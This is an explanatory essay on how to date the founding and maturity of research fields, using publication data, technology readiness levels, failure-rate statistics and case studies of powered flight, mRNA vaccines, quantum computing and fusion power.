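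Citron and Way (2018), in *Network assembly of scientific communities of varying size and specificity*, tested the method on a larger scale. They took 189,000 physics papers from arXiv, a website where researchers post their work, and used software to sort them into 50 topics by wording. In 22 topics, the papers' authors made the full transition to a densely connected group. In 17, they formed only a loose, branching group, and in 9, a large group barely formed or did not form at all.

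Randomly chosen sets of papers didn't produce the same pattern, so the transition isn't just an effect of a growing sample. But the results depended on the database. Ten topics, mostly experimental, formed a large connected group only when Citron and Way used Web of Science, a commercial database that covers experimental work better. They warn that lacking a transition doesn't mean a field is poorly established.

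The date also depends on how researchers treat old collaborations. The usual method keeps a link between co-authors forever, even if they wrote only one paper together. When Citron and Way removed links that co-authors hadn't renewed within two or five years, the large group formed much later in some topics and never formed in others. Quantum computing changed little with a five-year limit, which suggests that continuing work held its community together.

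### The rise and fall of fields on arXiv

Singh, Barme and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, looked for a pattern that covers both the growth and the decline of fields. They used about 1.5 million arXiv papers, labelled by their authors with 175 field tags. Because the total number of papers doubled every six years, they measured each field's share of a year's papers instead of its raw count.

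They fitted a Gumbel distribution, a curve that rises quickly and falls slowly. One parameter sets the year of the peak and another, β, sets the width. They divided each field's life into creation, adoption, peak, early decay and late decay, with boundaries at 2.5, 16, 50 and 84 percent of the area under the curve. The curve's formula gives 0.70β years for adoption, 0.97β for the peak stage and 1.38β for early decay. If β is 10 years, these stages last about 7, 10 and 14 years. As in the TIME model, the stages measure the width of a curve and don't show whether the field solved its problems.

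Singh and colleagues started with 175 fields and kept only those with at least ten years of activity, a single peak, and at least three years of data on either side of it. The curve fitted 66 of the remaining 72. Because the selection excluded fields that were still rising and fields that had revived, the good fit doesn't show that most fields rise and fall once.

This scheme dates a field from its first paper on arXiv, which opened in 1991, so combinatorics, a centuries-old branch of mathematics, appears to have begun in the late twentieth century. A shrinking share of papers can also hide growth. If a field publishes 50 percent more papers after six years while the total doubles, its share falls by a quarter, and the scheme could classify it as in decay even though it is publishing more.

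### Missing papers and unreliable counts

Growth curves and co-author networks both start with a literature search, which works worst on a field's earliest papers. Suppose researchers publish two papers a year for ten years under various names, then agree on a name and publish five a year. The field's tenth paper appears in year 5, but the tenth result in a search for the agreed name dates from year 12. McNamee and colleagues dropped scattered early papers partly because unsettled vocabulary made that part of the record unreliable. Their rule treats every topic the same way, but it can exclude pioneering papers.

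Bettencourt and Kaiser thought it was probably impossible to find a field's first papers automatically without knowing its later history. They recommended finding when researchers widely adopted the new ideas, then tracing the discovery back. They thought the tracing would usually be easy because young fields are small. But this method requires a historian again, and it can't date a field whose ideas nobody adopted.

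Even later in a field's life, different searches can give very different counts. In Bettencourt and Kaiser's 2008 study, the database for H5N1 influenza had 604 papers up to 2005. In their 2015 study, it had 86,885 papers up to 2011. For carbon nanotubes, the number fell from 30,521 to 13,500, although the later database covered six more years. Growth can't reduce a cumulative total, so they must have changed the search or the way they counted.

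Snodin and Kinniment originally hoped to define their establishment year with a numerical rule. They considered funding, patents, papers and how often a field's name appeared in books. Good data on funding and patents were hard to get, and mentions in books didn't capture what they wanted to measure. Paper counts came closer, but the searches probably missed early work and returned many irrelevant papers. The share of errors might also differ from field to field, so a comparison between fields could partly reflect how distinctive their names were.

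They gave up on the rule, and Snodin doubted that even a perfect count could show whether a field was self-sustaining. A hundred papers a year might come from a hundred independent groups or from a few laboratories that all relied on one funder. But he thought someone with more experience of publication data might do better, especially if the measure only had to track the idea loosely.

### Recent work on detecting new fields

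Much recent research on new fields aims to spot them early rather than date their beginnings. Researchers most often use fast growth as the sign of a new field, according to *Emerging and established topics in drone research* (2026). Some look for it within existing subject categories, while others first group papers by shared words, authors or citations and then look for growth within those groups.

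*China leads scientific trends; the West launches new ones* (2026) defines a research area as a keyword together with the 24 keywords that software places closest to it, so the method doesn't depend on a single name. It ranks the areas in each discipline by a score and counts the top 1 percent as emerging. This fixed percentage guarantees that every discipline has emerging areas, even if little is happening in it. The method is of little use for dating fields as old as fusion or artificial intelligence, because few papers from before 1990 list author-supplied keywords.

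Another possible sign of an emerging research area is that the earlier work its papers draw on becomes less divided into separate clusters, a pattern described in *Declining Modularity of Intellectual Bases During the Emergence of Research Areas* (2026). This would parallel, at the level of ideas, the merging of separate groups of authors.

Fitting a curve to a field that has already succeeded is much easier than recognising the field beforehand. *Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (2026) sets out a stricter test, in which predictions are sealed in advance, and applies it to a detection method and eight research funders. This could show whether a method recognises growth before other people notice it. But growth can begin long after the first deliberate work, so finding that earlier date still requires searching the documents.

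## Choosing the maturity point

A doctor or an engineer can't learn from a topic's established point whether its results are safe to use. That takes a criterion of maturity that refers to what a field can do. At least five criteria are in use, and they run from weak to strong:

- a self-sustaining field
- normal science
- a first working product
- wide adoption
- reliable practical output

When a field meets a stronger criterion, users can rely on it for more. Fields don't always meet the criteria in order of strength. Many cancer drugs, for instance, worked before anyone had a settled theory of how. A method can also be reliable while only a few specialists use it.

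### What each criterion requires

To show that a field is self-sustaining, a historian needs funding records and a count of independent research groups. Being self-sustaining is a weak criterion for maturity because it concerns the researchers' position more than their results. A self-sustaining field can still fall short of normal science, because researchers can agree on their problems without agreeing on how to solve them. After 1956, AI researchers shared the aim of building machines that reason and learn, but they argued for decades over whether to build them from logical rules or artificial neurons.

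One sign that a field has reached normal science is that its researchers have stopped arguing about the basics. Kuhn thought that once researchers shared a framework, they left the basics to textbooks and wrote short papers that only colleagues could follow. A historian can therefore look for the first standard textbook and check whether rival schools still write their own. A field can pass this test without having a product. Fusion researchers have long shared textbooks on the physics of hot, electrically charged gases, but by 2015 they had still not built a power station.

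Of the five, a first working product is the easiest to date, because inventors usually announce it. But they also choose the conditions of the demonstration and need to succeed only once. The 2013 burger showed that people could grow meat from cells and eat it, but no shop sold any at the time.

Wide adoption, as measured by sales figures and surveys of users, is some evidence of maturity because people seldom keep paying for something useless, but sometimes they do. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011), a review of how long health research takes to reach patients, describes one such case. Doctors widely gave the drug lidocaine to heart-attack patients as a precaution for 25 years, with no evidence that it worked. A forecaster who equated maturity with adoption would have called the treatment mature throughout.

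Customers and governments can also impose a technology before anyone has tested it. *Understanding and Improving Technology Transfer in Software Engineering* (Pfleeger, 1999) gives the example of formal methods, mathematical techniques for specifying and checking software. The British Ministry of Defence insisted on them for safety-critical systems when there was little evidence of how much they helped. Other organisations bought software design tools that later disappeared from the market.

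Reliable practical output means results that ordinary practitioners can use for a stated purpose with a known and acceptable failure rate. Establishing it requires a record of outcomes that includes the failures. Few historians of a field will find such a record already compiled, which is probably the main reason forecasters settle for something weaker.

### Six phases of software technology

In the early 1980s the US Defense Department worried that new software methods were reaching its projects too slowly. In *Software Technology Maturation*, Redwine and Riddle (1985) set out to measure the delay. They divided the life of a technology into six phases and dated the event that began each one. *Software Technology Maturation and Software Security* (Locklear, 2019) describes the phases and events in detail.

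| Phase | What happens | What ends it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Basic research | People investigate ideas and frame the problem | A key idea, or a clear statement of the problem |
| 2. Concept formulation | Ideas circulate informally and people solve parts of the problem | A clear solution, in a paper or a demonstration |
| 3. Development and extension | Developers try the technology out and generalise it | A version that people can use |
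| 4. Internal enhancement and exploration | The developers' own group applies it to real problems and writes training material | Use outside that group |
| 5. External enhancement and exploration | A wider group does the same | Substantial evidence of value |
| 6. Popularisation | Companies sell and support production-quality versions | No end, but milestones at 40 and 70 percent of the community |

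The best-known result is a mean of 17 years, with a range from 11 to 23. According to Pfleeger, this is the time from concept formulation to the point where someone could start to popularise the technology. Writers have often used the figure as a rule of thumb, but some have changed the start or end point. Locklear counts the 23 years of the slowest case from basic research, one phase earlier. Shaw and Clements (2006), in *The Golden Age of Software Architecture*, describe the typical 15 to 20 years as the time a technology takes to enter widespread use, which goes well beyond being ready for it.

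The difference matters because Redwine and Riddle also found that a developed technology took an average of 7.5 years to become widely available. If those years come after the 17, wide availability takes 24.5 years. Locklear says they end at popularisation, which would put them within the 17 and leave 9.5 years for developing the technology. A forecast of the time to a first working product could therefore be wrong by a factor of almost two.

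Shaw and Clements applied the six phases to software architecture, the study of how to organise the large-scale structure of programs. They date basic research to 1985–1994, concept formulation to 1992–1996, and the start of popularisation to 2000. The field took 15 years to reach popularisation counting from basic research, which fits the rule of thumb well. Counting from concept formulation, as Pfleeger does, it took only 8 years, which is faster than any case in the original study. The phases also overlap by years, and the dates leave out foundational work from the 1960s and 1970s, which would bring the total to well over 20 years.

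Pfleeger objects that Redwine and Riddle were imprecise about what counted as a "technology". Their 17 examples included the Unix operating system, the whole of software engineering, and a US Air Force regulation. Programmers choose to use an operating system, but the Air Force imposes a regulation by order, so an average over both doesn't describe either very well. Pfleeger still found the results interesting because the wait was long for every kind of technology.

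The milestones of 40 and 70 percent have a similar weakness, because someone has to decide who belongs to the community. Suppose that 60,000 of a million programmers write compilers (programs that translate code into machine instructions), and 30,000 of them use a particular tool to do it. The tool is used by 3 percent of all programmers but 50 percent of compiler writers, so it has passed the 40 percent milestone only if the community is limited to compiler writers. Pfleeger recommends counting only the people for whom a technology is suitable, but admits that they are not always easy to identify.

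The sample was also small. By Locklear's account, the experts' case studies dated 14 technologies, and only six had reached popularisation by 1985. At most six can have supplied a complete time, so the mean of 17 years leaves out the slow ones that had not yet reached that stage. Redwine and Riddle knew they had too few cases to establish a normal maturation time. They also thought it would be difficult, if not impossible, to predict one technology's timeline from those of others, so people who quote the 17 years as a forecast are going against their advice.

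### Technology readiness levels

Engineers at NASA developed another scale in the 1970s to settle disagreements between researchers, who thought a technology was ready to fly, and mission planners, who were less sure. NASA published nine levels in 1995, and the US Defense Department has required them in new procurement programmes since 2001. ESA's *Technology Readiness Level* lists nine almost identical levels, which are an international standard for space systems. The table follows NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, except at level 6.

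| Level | What someone has to show |
|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles, in a peer-reviewed publication |
| 2 | An idea for an application, still speculative |
| 3 | Proof of concept, through analysis and laboratory experiments |
| 4 | A rough assembly of components that works in the laboratory |
| 5 | A better assembly that works in a relevant environment, such as simulated conditions of use |
| 6 | A prototype that works in a relevant environment |
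| 7 | A prototype that works in the environment where people will use it |
| 8 | The finished system, qualified through tests |
| 9 | The finished system, after a successful mission |

The scale requires better evidence than sales figures. From level 3 to level 8, developers have to document results that agree with their predictions, so a lucky demonstration that nobody can explain shouldn't pass. Some evidence also links the levels to cost and schedule. *Technology readiness levels at 40* (Olechowski, Eppinger and Joglekar, 2015) cites a study of 62 US defence programmes. Those whose technologies had reached level 7 by the start of system development finished almost on time and on budget. In the others, development costs grew by an average of 32 percent and the schedule slipped by 20 months.

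But none of the levels specifies a failure rate. For level 9, NASA requires documented results from just one actual mission. The US Government Accountability Office's *TRA Guide* advises managers to start developing a product when its technology reaches at least level 6 and preferably level 7. Manufacturers then test reliability during product development and keep checking it when production begins. A technology can therefore be "mature" enough for a large investment while its reliability is still unknown.

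The levels also apply only to one configuration in one environment. Olechowski and colleagues explain that NASA's handbook reserves level 9 for a unit identical to the proven one, operating in identical surroundings. The same unit drops to level 5 in a different configuration. Upgrades start again too. In an example from National Academies Press' *Grading NASA's Solar System Exploration Program*, a new engine for a reusable launch vehicle doesn't begin at level 9 just because the old vehicle had reached it. This strictness helps anyone dating a field distinguish one device's success from knowledge of how to make devices of that kind.

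Olechowski and colleagues interviewed staff at seven organisations, including NASA, BP and Google, and collected 15 complaints about the scale. Several concern its use as a measure of maturity. The scale rates components one at a time, although many failures happen where components meet. Assessors also disagree, and a manager at John Deere noticed that the person who favours a technology tends to rate it highest. The wording varies too. In the version that Olechowski and colleagues reproduce, level 6 requires a "relevant" environment, while NASA's own table has "operational" for both level 6 and level 7.

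For a forecaster, the most serious complaint is that the levels don't measure time or effort. An engineering manager at BP described a whole safety system that was rated level 3 because its new valves were at level 3, which alarmed management. A test in a pressure chamber could have moved the valves to level 5 very quickly. Elsewhere, moving up the same two levels might take ten years, so a field at level 6 isn't two-thirds of the way to level 9.

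### Three ways to reach 17 years

Health researchers often say that research takes an average of 17 years to reach clinical practice. Morris and colleagues reviewed 23 papers that quantified such delays and found three sources for the 17-year figure, each of which had measured something different.

Balas and Boren estimated the time from original research to use in practice by adding up earlier studies of separate stages. One of those studies gave a range of 6 to 13 years for its stage, and Morris and colleagues calculate that including that range gives a total of 17 to 23 years. Grant and his co-authors traced the research papers behind five advances in the care of newborn babies back through four generations of citations. The span was 13 years for one advance, 21 for another and 17 for the remaining three. Wratschko estimated that drugs take 10 to 17 years from discovery to market, with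 a mean of 12.

The agreement may be a coincidence. Morris and colleagues suggest it could also arise because citation indexes, files and memories rarely reach back far enough to reveal longer delays. If so, the 17 years partly measure how far back people can look, much as Project Hindsight's window limited what its teams could find.

Studies outside medicine report similar figures for different intervals, which makes the intervals easy to confuse. Redwine and Riddle found that software technologies also took a mean of 17 years, in their case to become ready for popularisation. A year earlier, the title of a paper by Riddle (1984), *The magic number eighteen plus or minus three*, had given a range of 15 to 21. Snodin and Kinniment's median was 18, but they measured how long fields took to secure their funding and their community. The similarity of these figures therefore doesn't show that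 new fields need 17 or 18 years to mature.

An error in the span can change decisions. In one estimate, the health benefits of British research on heart disease gave an annual return of 9 percent, assuming a 17-year delay. The return would be 13 percent with a 10-year delay and 6 percent with a 25-year delay.

Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take*, tried to fix the problem by replacing the single total with a series of dated events. They cut nearly 200 candidates to 11, including the funding proposal, the main publication, regulatory approval, first routine use and the first official guideline. They wanted each event to have a clear date that a researcher could find in ordinary records. The last event, when a treatment becomes standard practice, matters most to patients but was the hardest to define, and their only guidance for it is that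 it will vary.

Substitutes for the date of use in practice can make the count of years too short or too long. Doctors may ignore a guideline for years, so a count that stops at the guideline is too short. They may also use a treatment before any guideline recommends it, which makes the count too long. Only one of the studies that Morris and colleagues reviewed ended with use in practice.

### A test for reliable practical output

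A forecaster who chooses reliable practical output as the maturity point needs a test that two people could apply and get the same year. It can have five parts:

1. a stated purpose
2. use by people other than the inventors
3. a known failure rate
4. known limits of use
5. success predicted in advance

Suppose engineers invent an ultrasonic method and state that its purpose is to find cracks longer than a millimetre in steel turbine blades. Without a statement like this, nobody could say what counts as a failure, and the engineers could excuse a missed crack by saying the method was never meant to find cracks of that kind.

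Use by other people means that airline inspectors get the same results after ordinary training, without an inventor's help. Inventors often know tricks that aren't in the manual. Redwine and Riddle treated this step as the start of their fifth phase.

The failure rate might be one missed crack in a thousand. It has to come from a count of failures among a known number of attempts, since a list of successes doesn't show how many attempts were made. The rate doesn't have to be low. A weather forecast that is wrong one day in five can be useful to a farmer who knows how often it is wrong. The acceptable rate depends on the purpose, and a forecaster dating a field should fix it before looking up any dates, to avoid the temptation to pick a rate that gives a convenient year.

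The inspectors need to know the method's limits so that they can tell when to stop trusting it. For example, it might miss cracks under thick paint. NASA's rule about identical configurations and surroundings is a strict version of this requirement. The limits can be narrow, as long as users can recognise when they are outside them.

For the last part of the test, the engineers say which blades are cracked before anyone cuts them open. If they explain the results only afterwards, they can make an explanation fit any result. The readiness levels include a similar requirement. Lidocaine's promoters could have failed this part of the test most quickly, by predicting that a trial would show fewer deaths and then counting the deaths.

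The maturity point is the year a field first meets all five parts, so it depends on whichever part is met last. The turbine method might have the following history, counted from its founding in 1970.

| Event | Year | Years since founding |
|---|---|---|
| Stated purpose | 1975 | 5 |
| First working device | 1978 | 8 |
| Use by outside inspectors | 1984 | 14 |
| Success predicted in advance | 1986 | 16 |
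| Wide adoption | 1990 | 20 |
| Known limits of use | 1995 | 25 |
| Known failure rate | 2001 | 31 |

The same field took 8 years to mature if maturity means the first working product, 20 if it means wide adoption, and 31 if it means passing the five-part test.

The test dates when people learned that the method was reliable, rather than when it became reliable. The method may have been just as reliable in 1984 as in 2001, when somebody measured its reliability. The later date is more useful to someone deciding whether to depend on a method, because in 1984 an airline couldn't have told this method from a worse one. A historian interested in when engineers achieved something might reasonably prefer the earlier date.

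The test applies to fewer fields than the weaker criteria do. Cosmologists don't aim at a practical output, so their field can reach normal science but can never pass the test. In a broad field, the forecaster also has to specify which output the test applies to. Medicine had reliable vaccines long before it had reliable treatments for cancer, so giving the whole of medicine one maturity point makes little sense.

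### How many trials a failure rate needs

If a method has failed 12 times in 6,000 attempts, its failure rate is roughly 1 in 500. Good methods often haven't failed at all, which makes their failure rates harder to estimate. The rate may still be above zero, and the rule of three gives the highest plausible rate for a method with no recorded failures.

Let p be the chance of failure in each trial, and suppose that the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chance of failure in another. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set this chance to 5 percent:

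(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives:

p ≈ 3/n

If n trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence. Cook (2010), in *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet*, gives the example of a proofreader who finds no errors in 20 pages. The share of pages with an error could still be as high as 15 percent. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications or have not yet had a disaster of their own. They advise using it for more than 30 patients. For smaller numbers, the exact upper limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 95 percent for a single trial. So a spacecraft that has reached readiness level 9 after one successful mission could,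 on that evidence alone, belong to a type that fails 95 percent of the time.

To show that a method fails less than once in a thousand uses, its developers need about 3,000 trials without a failure. At 100 trials a day, that takes a month. A standard of one in a million requires 3 million trials, which would take 82 years at the same pace. If one trial fails, the number required rises by more than half, so the one-in-a-thousand standard would then take about 4,750 trials.

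A method ten times better than the standard can still fail such a test. If its true failure rate is 1 in 10,000, it has about a 26 percent chance of failing at least once in 3,000 trials, and its developers would then have to go on testing. Strict standards therefore delay the maturity point both because they require many trials and because bad luck can make extra rounds necessary.

The assumption of independence fails whenever a common cause can produce many failures together. Suppose a factory makes 3,000 parts in 30 batches of 100, and a bad batch of metal ruins every part made from it. If all 3,000 parts pass, the factory has in effect tested only 30 batches. The limit is then 3/30, or 10 percent of batches, instead of one part in a thousand. Repeating the same test on the same software is even worse, because the program will usually give the same answer each time, so later runs add almost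 no information.

The trials also have to resemble later use. Three thousand summer flights are a poor guide to icing on the wings. If engineers change the design halfway through, the earlier trials tested a different design. If an opponent is looking for the weak spot, as with a lock or a cipher, failures no longer come at a steady rate. A lock that has resisted 3,000 random keys can still open every time for a burglar who has found the right trick. The same difficulty arises with AI systems that people try to misuse.

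According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, combining several of these limits compounds their pessimism, which can make a system look worse than the evidence suggests. Suppose a machine has ten parts, any of which can stop it, and each part has passed 3,000 independent trials. The limit for each part is 1 in 1,000, and adding the ten limits gives 1 in 100 for the machine. But if the ten failure rates added up to 1 in 100, the chance of all ten parts passing every trial would be about one in ten trillion. Treating the trials as joint evidence lowers the limit for the machine to 1 in 1,000, provided that assembling the parts doesn't cause new failures.

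Engineers who need a one-in-a-million failure rate seldom run 3 million trials and often add a second safeguard instead. If two safeguards each fail once in a thousand times and fail independently, they fail together once in a million times, and about 3,000 clean trials of each would support the two separate rates. But suppose one in every hundred failures of the first safeguard has a cause that also disables the second, such as a power cut. They then fail together about 11 times in a million. Testing each safeguard separately, even millions of times, wouldn't reveal this. The engineers would have to test the two together or understand what makes each of them fail.

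## Four fields timed under different dates

The histories of four fields show how much the choice of dates matters. Powered flight and mRNA vaccines have reached the public, while quantum computing and fusion power have been self-sustaining research fields for decades but have not yet done the job they were founded to do.

The founding date of each of the four fields can be the year someone stated the idea, the year someone first worked on it deliberately, or the year of a decisive result, one that persuaded people the goal was within reach. The maturity date can be the year the field became self-sustaining, had its first working product, or had reliable practical output. Pairing each founding date with each maturity date gives nine possible maturation times per field.

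Here "first working product" means the first version that did the field's job and that its makers offered to users, so that the term fits both an aeroplane and a vaccine. A quantum computer's job is to perform a useful calculation that ordinary computers can't practically do, and a fusion reactor's is to supply electricity.

### Powered flight

In 1799 the English baronet George Cayley engraved a silver disc with a design for a flying machine that had fixed wings, a tail and a separate means of propulsion. Leonardo da Vinci had drawn flying machines three centuries earlier, but most of them had flapping wings. Cayley began experimenting in 1804, when he measured the lift of a wing on a rotating arm and flew a model glider. The decisive result came on 17 December 1903, when Orville and Wilbur Wright made four powered flights, the longest lasting 59 seconds.

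The Wrights' 1903 machine was only a demonstration. By October 1905 they had one that could circle and stay up for more than half an hour, and they offered it to the US War Department, so 1905 is the year of the first working product.

By Snodin and Kinniment's test, 1909 is a reasonable year to say flight became self-sustaining. That year, Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel, the US Army bought a Wright aeroplane, the British government set up a committee on aeronautics, and rival builders competed at Reims, so no single backer could have ended the field by withdrawing.

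The date for reliable practical output is less certain because it depends on how many accidents are acceptable. One possible date is 1936, when the Douglas DC-3 entered airline service. By then, passengers could buy a ticket and the US government was counting accidents. A stricter standard might move the date to the arrival of jet airliners in the late 1950s, about 20 years later.

### mRNA vaccines

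Messenger RNA, or mRNA, carries a cell's instructions for making a protein. An mRNA vaccine delivers the instructions for part of a virus, so that the body makes that part and learns to recognise it.

In January 1988 Robert Malone, a student at the Salk Institute, wrote in his notebook that RNA might work as a drug. In 1989 he and two colleagues published a method for getting mRNA into cells with fatty droplets. That paper can serve as the field's first deliberate work.

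Snodin and Kinniment say that research on mRNA treatments started in the early 1990s and became self-sustaining in 2005, at most 15 years later. But every field in Snodin's list except genetic circuits took at least 16 years. Their founding date for mRNA must therefore be 1989 or earlier, which fits Malone's paper better than it fits their own summary.

The field nearly died in between. In the mid-1990s mRNA caused deadly side effects in animals, and funders came to see it as a dead end, particularly as treatments based on DNA looked more promising. After about a decade of work on the problem, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed in 2005 that changing one of the building blocks of RNA kept it from setting off severe inflammation. This was the decisive result, and Snodin and Kinniment use it to date the field as self-sustaining because companies then became interested.

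The first working product arrived in December 2020, when British and then American regulators authorised the Pfizer–BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine. A trial of about 43,000 people had measured its failure rate, with 8 people in the vaccinated group and 162 in the placebo group falling ill.

Reliable practical output followed in 2021, when ordinary nurses were giving the vaccine on a huge scale and doctors had learned some of its limits, including a rare inflammation of the heart and protection that faded over months. This came only a year after the first product because the law requires a vaccine's makers to measure how often it works before they sell it. The Wrights faced no such requirement, and a dependable airliner came three decades after their first product.

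### Quantum computing

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, which can hold combinations of 0 and 1. In 1980 the physicist Paul Benioff published a description of a computer that would run on the laws of quantum mechanics. Describing the machine in detail was already theoretical work, so 1980 serves as the year of both the idea and the first deliberate work. Snodin's list also requires a founding date of 1980 or earlier. Anyone who finds Benioff's paper too abstract could start in 1985, when David Deutsch described a universal quantum computer, and subtract five years from the figures.

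Shor's algorithm was the decisive result in quantum computing, in 1994, and the US government's call for research made the field self-sustaining in 1996. Faster progress than expected on the first quantum logic gates, the basic operations of a quantum computer, may have helped.

In late 2026 quantum computing still had no working product, in the sense used here, although its supporters had announced some large advances. On 30 July 2026 IBM and the University of Chicago reported that a processor using 70 qubits had taken about 15 minutes to finish a calculation beyond the practical reach of ordinary computers. They declared the field "firmly in the quantum advantage era". As late as December, Rojas (2026) wrote in *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes* that no supercomputer could check the answer in a reasonable time.

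Ordinary computers had already done so. Qiu, Qing and colleagues (2026) recount in *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* that other researchers soon calculated the exact probability of every answer the processor had given. The experimenters then posted a 64-qubit version with a different layout. Qiu and colleagues reproduced that version, and an earlier 70-qubit one, on eight graphics processors. For the 64-qubit version, their fidelity (closeness to the ideal output, where 1 is perfect) was at least 0.908, while the quantum processor's certified minimum was 0.349. The two runs took 864 and 870 seconds.

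Qiu and colleagues trace the weakness to the experiment's built-in checks, which made it attractive because they let the experimenters confirm its quality without simulating it. The experimenters could add the operations that make a circuit hard to simulate only where the checks wouldn't detect them. Those places were mostly near the end of the circuit, where such operations add little work for an ordinary computer. Only one of the 314 operations was in the first 50 of the circuit's 73 layers.

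In 2019, a 53-qubit quantum processor took 200 seconds to complete a task that, by the best estimate at the time, would take an ordinary computer 10,000 years. Better methods on ordinary computers cut this to days, then hours, then minutes, and finally produced better results than the quantum processor in less time. A forecaster who had recorded 2019 as the year quantum computers first beat ordinary ones would have had to delete that date, because this maturity point depends on a rival technology that is also improving.

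*Quantum computational advantage in random-circuit sampling on IBM superconducting quantum computers* (2026) describes another candidate, a 61-qubit calculation that would take the Frontier supercomputer about 110 years. That estimate also assumes a particular classical method. Even if no classical method ever caught up, the field still wouldn't have a product, because these tasks were designed to compare quantum and classical computers, and nobody needs their answers.

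The uses people do want, such as factoring large numbers, require a fault-tolerant machine, which keeps calculating correctly even when its parts make errors. Qiu and colleagues write that such machines do not yet exist. Researchers are building their components. One is the logical qubit, which spreads information over several physical qubits to allow errors to be caught and corrected. In *Entangled logical qubits on a superconducting quantum processor*, Harper, Kolesnikow and colleagues (2026) transferred quantum states and operations among three logical qubits with fidelities of 78 to 93 percent. Rojas reports a record-low failure rate of 0.0005 percent for Quantinuum's Helios processor. He also quotes a physicist at Sandia National Laboratories who thinks a scaled-up version could do useful work with fewer than a million physical qubits.

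Cooter (2026), in *Practical quantum computers are over a decade away, says NEC*, reports that the Japanese company NEC has stopped developing a quantum computer because of the cost and the time it would take to make a profit. If NEC is right that practical machines are over a decade away, the first working product will come at least 56 years after Benioff's paper.

### Fusion power

Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy. In 1920 the astronomer Arthur Eddington suggested that stars shine by turning hydrogen into helium, and hoped people might one day control the same energy. In 1938 Arthur Kantrowitz and Eastman Jacobs, at the Langley laboratory in Virginia, tried to heat hydrogen inside a magnetic field. Their device failed, and the laboratory ended the project.

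Many accounts date the start of fusion research later than the Langley experiment. *National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone* (Physics Today, 2022) described controlled fusion research as nearly 70 years old, which fits the national programmes of the early 1950s. But Snodin's list requires a founding date of 1939 or earlier, so the Langley experiment fits it better. The field became self-sustaining in 1955, 17 years after that experiment but only 4 years after a false report of success in 1951 set off a race between governments.

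That race also explains why fusion research became self-sustaining so long before it had a decisive result. Governments funded it because they feared falling behind, and they expected fusion to go from discovery to use within a few years, as fission had. The decisive result came on 5 December 2022 at the National Ignition Facility in California. A laser shot of 2.05 megajoules yielded 3.15 megajoules of energy, according to Thomas, of the American Institute of Physics. Q, the ratio of energy out to energy in, was therefore about 1.5.

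The input in that ratio is the energy of the laser beams, not the electricity the laser used. *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth* (nuclear-news, 2026) reports that no fusion experiment has yet produced more electricity than its facility consumes. The field therefore still had no working product in September 2026.

Progress continues, and the fusion industry has received $14.2 billion in funding since 2021, according to Marshall (2026) in *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public*. Commonwealth Fusion Systems is finishing SPARC, a machine designed to exceed a Q of 10. In *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy*, a post on the company's blog, Shankland (2026) said in August that SPARC would start operating within months. He also confirmed that the National Ignition Facility was still the only machine to have passed a Q of 1.

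Several companies promise commercial plants by the early 2030s. *Nuclear-fusion firm says plant will deliver electricity to grid* (Gibney, 2026) reports that some researchers want to see results from a working reactor first. At least one company, Helion, has begun to hedge about when it will sell electricity, according to *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026).

### The dates and the durations

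The first table collects the dates. "Open" means that the field had not reached the point by December 2026.

| Field | Idea stated | First deliberate work | Decisive result | Self-sustaining | First working product | Reliable practical output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | 1799 | 1804 | 1903 | 1909 | 1905 | 1936 |
| mRNA vaccines | 1988 | 1989 | 2005 | 2005 | 2020 | 2021 |
| Quantum computing | 1980 | 1980 | 1994 | 1996 | open | open |
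| Fusion power | 1920 | 1938 | 2022 | 1955 | open | open |

Subtracting each founding date from each maturity point gives the maturation times in years. A plus sign marks an open cell, where the number is the wait so far.

| Field and founding date | To self-sustaining | To first working product | To reliable practical output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight, from the idea | 110 | 106 | 137 |
| Flight, from deliberate work | 105 | 101 | 132 |
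| Flight, from the decisive result | 6 | 2 | 33 |
| mRNA, from the idea | 17 | 32 | 33 |
| mRNA, from deliberate work | 16 | 31 | 32 |
| mRNA, from the decisive result | 0 | 15 | 16 |
| Quantum, from the idea | 16 | 46+ | 46+ |
| Quantum, from deliberate work | 16 | 46+ | 46+ |
| Quantum, from the decisive result | 2 | 32+ | 32+ |
| Fusion, from the idea | 35 | 106+ | 106+ |
| Fusion, from deliberate work | 17 | 88+ | 88+ |
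| Fusion, from the decisive result | −67 | 4+ | 4+ |

Two values make no sense as maturation times. The value for mRNA is zero because the same 2005 discovery marks both the start and the end. The value for fusion is minus 67 because fusion had secure funding long before its decisive result. Both are reasons to distrust a decisive result as a founding date.

### Which choice moves the figure more

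A forecaster can compare the two choices by counting the years between the earliest and latest date for each.

| Field | Spread of all three founding dates | Spread without the decisive result | Spread of maturity points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight | 104 | 5 | 31 |
| mRNA vaccines | 17 | 1 | 16 |
| Quantum computing | 14 | 0 | 30+ |
| Fusion power | 102 | 18 | 71+ |

When all three founding dates are allowed, the choice of founding date matters much more than the choice of maturity point for flight, the maturity point matters more for quantum computing, and the two matter almost equally for mRNA. For fusion, the founding date has mattered more so far, but that will change if the field still lacks reliable practical output after 2057. If the decisive result is excluded as a founding date, the maturity point matters more in all four fields. A forecaster who counts only from the idea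 or the first deliberate work should therefore spend most of their effort deciding what counts as mature.

The reasons for the spread differ from field to field. Powered flight depended on light petrol engines, which engineers built only decades after Cayley died in 1857. He understood a good deal about wings, and more research on them in 1820 would probably have done little to bring forward the first powered flight. Counting from 1804 measures how long the whole problem took, including the wait for an engine. If the count started in 1899, when the Wrights began their own work and most of the parts existed, the time to a first working product would fall from 101 years to 6.

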